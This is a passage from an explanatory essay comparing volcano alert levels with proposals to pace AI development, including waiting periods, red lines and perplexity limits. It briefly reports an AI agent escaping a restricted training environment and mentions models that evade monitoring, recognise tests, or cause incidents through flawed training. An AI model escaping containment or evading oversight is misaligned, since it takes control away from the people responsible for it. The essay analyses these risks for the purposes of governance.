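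Evacuating a town has no effect on the volcano, but pausing AI development changes the hazard itself. A pause could therefore be much more valuable than an evacuation, because it can prevent the harm rather than only move people out of its way. But a warning that leads to a pause is also harder to evaluate. After an evacuation, everyone can see whether the volcano erupted. If companies pause and nothing bad happens, the pause may have worked or the danger may never have existed, so nobody could calculate a success rate for such warnings the way Winson and colleagues did for volcanoes.

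A pause in AI development can also shift the danger elsewhere, because rivals who keep going gain an advantage. Towns near a volcano don't normally gain an advantage when a neighboring town evacuates. When an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company described this pause as having "a real competitive cost".

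Finally, there may be no safe distance from AI. Officials at Pinatubo could set an evacuation zone around the volcano and enlarge it as the danger grew. Some AI harms can also be contained. For example, a company can deny internet access to a model that is good at hacking. But if people lost control of a system much more capable than themselves, moving to another town or country might not help. Because evacuation may not work, the steps on an AI scale have to restrict what companies do with a model, such as using it for research or releasing it.

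### Will AI give a clear alarm?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned about AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event would make it obvious that the time had come to act. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling out a questionnaire. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected the signs from AI to be as ambiguous as the smoke. Experts would keep disagreeing until very late, and even the people closest to a breakthrough might not see it coming. His example was Wilbur Wright, who thought in 1901 that powered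 flight was fifty years away and flew two years later.

In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, doubted that embarrassment was the main reason people in such experiments stayed put. They might reasonably have taken the others' calm as evidence that there was no danger. She also pointed out that people respond to many risks without a single agreed signal. Evidence can accumulate, and public discussion can gradually make concern respectable.

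The events of 2026 look more like Grace's account. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that companies had to slow down. It would now be hard to argue that only eccentrics can express this fear. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, gave a 15% chance to a scenario in which experts agreed so clearly by the late 2020s that no major news organization would deny the near-term risk.

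But Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the argument. Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI self-acceleration, and development continued. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now acknowledges that clearer warnings may come. It compares AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad but can't learn much from each case because they don't know that mercury is the poison.

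Pinatubo supports a modest version of both views. The explosion of June 12 was a very clear alarm, but most people near the volcano had already left by then on weaker evidence, under a plan tied to the alert levels. If AI won't produce an obvious alarm on its own, governments and companies can agree on one in advance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what might serve as a warning, and how to respond to it, among the questions that still need research.

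### Graded levels or one stopping line?

The argument for graded levels is that a measure with small downsides is worth taking at a much lower probability of disaster than one with large downsides. A single threshold therefore means doing too little before it and perhaps too much after it. Graded levels also let people practice. Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement comes in degrees too, though people too often treat it as either present or absent. It ranges from AI that helps filter data, which companies have used for years, to AI that builds its own successors without any human involvement or understanding.

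The strongest objection to staged levels is that a series of small steps may never lead to a stop. Each new level looks only slightly worse than the last, and people get used to it. At Whakaari, the level rose to 2 and the tours continued. Staged warnings also depend on having time to move through the levels, an objection Hoblitt raised at Pinatubo. AI that speeds up its own development could pass several levels between two assessments.

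Supporters of a fixed line want to avoid this. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* defines a red line as a limit that should trigger a major response from developers or governments once AI crosses it. One example comes from a statement by scientists who met in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Rivals can more easily agree on one rule than on a scale, and everyone can see when somebody breaks it. Häggström (2026) goes further in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and thinks developers should stop now. He compares them to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down.

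Nobody knows where the line should be, and the measurements are too rough to show when a company reaches it. For example, METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic ran from well below a doubling to well above it. If the line were set at exactly a doubling, a company and its critics could argue for months about whether the company had crossed it. If crossing it meant a complete halt, the company would also have a strong incentive to conclude that it hadn't.

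It seems best to combine graded levels for less burdensome precautions with a fixed limit at the top. The limit would be easier to enforce if it prohibited an action, such as letting a model design and train its successor without human approval, than if it depended on an estimated speed. Montserrat's observatory used its levels in a similarly concrete way, to determine who could enter which zone. An inspector would still need access to the company's computers to check compliance, and people would have to define what counts as approval, because an engineer who clicks "yes" a thousand times a day provides little supervision.

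### A wait before a new model helps build the next

On November 30, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for limiting the pace of AI. Anthropic's Amodei outlined US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out their proposals in *People must remain in control of the future*.

| | Amodei's waiting period | Altman and Brockman's limits |
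|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | A score for how well a model predicts text |
| What companies may not do | Use the new model to improve future models | Go past the current limit |
| When it ends | After perhaps 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it | When companies show that they have enough safeguards |
| Who decides | A qualified agency | They name nobody |

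Amodei's plan has an agency to supervise it, but the wait can end just because time has passed. Altman and Brockman's plan has a better condition for ending the wait, but no one to judge whether a company has met it. An agency that ended the wait only after a company had demonstrated its safeguards would be better than either plan.

A waiting period has the advantage of not requiring a forecast. Officials only need to decide whether a model is much more capable than the last, and evaluators then have two or three months to examine the model before it can affect its successor. But a fixed period may be too long for one model and too short for another. Fixed waits for lowering a volcano's alert have the same weakness.

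In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses his group's model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model. The total delay is much shorter than the sum of all the waits, presumably because researchers can keep using the previous AI model during each wait.

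Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. In Lifland's model, this would gain about two weeks, and four weeks if the company kept it up. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next AI model by six weeks, which would gain only two or three days in Lifland's model, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Häggström calls the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. The trial is clearly weak protection, but it is more useful as a rehearsal, because companies will learn which uses of a model are hard to block before a law depends on blocking them.

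Lifland wants to pause as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years and that the United States isn't that far ahead of China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long the safety work will take and whether China would agree to slow down, and we can't learn either from volcano alert levels.

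### Limits based on perplexity

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring AI's progress by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. Software first divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then gives each possible next token a probability, and the score depends on the probability p that it gave the correct one:

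loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it one-half would have a perplexity of 2, which is better. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure, although he doesn't know what they will be. Altman and Brockman have not said where the limit should start or what would happen to a company that broke it.

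Companies can't compare their perplexity scores directly, as Manheim points out, because Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models both give a word a one-in-four chance. If one company treats the word as a single token, the perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens, each with a one-in-two chance, the perplexity is 2, although both models predict the word equally well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test text. Scoring it per character instead of per token would remove this particular problem.

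Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). One is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterward through reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and receives rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

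| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

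Kaplan's other objection is that companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it would give that letter a probability of zero. An auditor would catch this immediately, but subtler tricks would be harder to detect, and it might not be clear whether an unusual training method was a trick.

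Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but the objections are sound, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress after pretraining. The measure is still useful, though, because Kaplan thinks loss indicates the least a model can do, not the most. Sulfur dioxide is a similar sign at volcanoes, since a large amount is good evidence of magma but a small amount doesn't rule it out. A very low loss could therefore justify stopping, but a higher loss wouldn't be good evidence that continuing is safe.

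Kaplan would also measure a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures would be harder to cheat all at once, but the first two depend on tests that a model might recognize as tests.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if an outside body enforces it. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place. If the limit were then relaxed, or one company broke it, those methods could quickly produce most of the postponed progress. They would therefore restrict research on better pretraining methods as well as the size of the next step. Inspectors would then need to see far more of a company's work than a single score.
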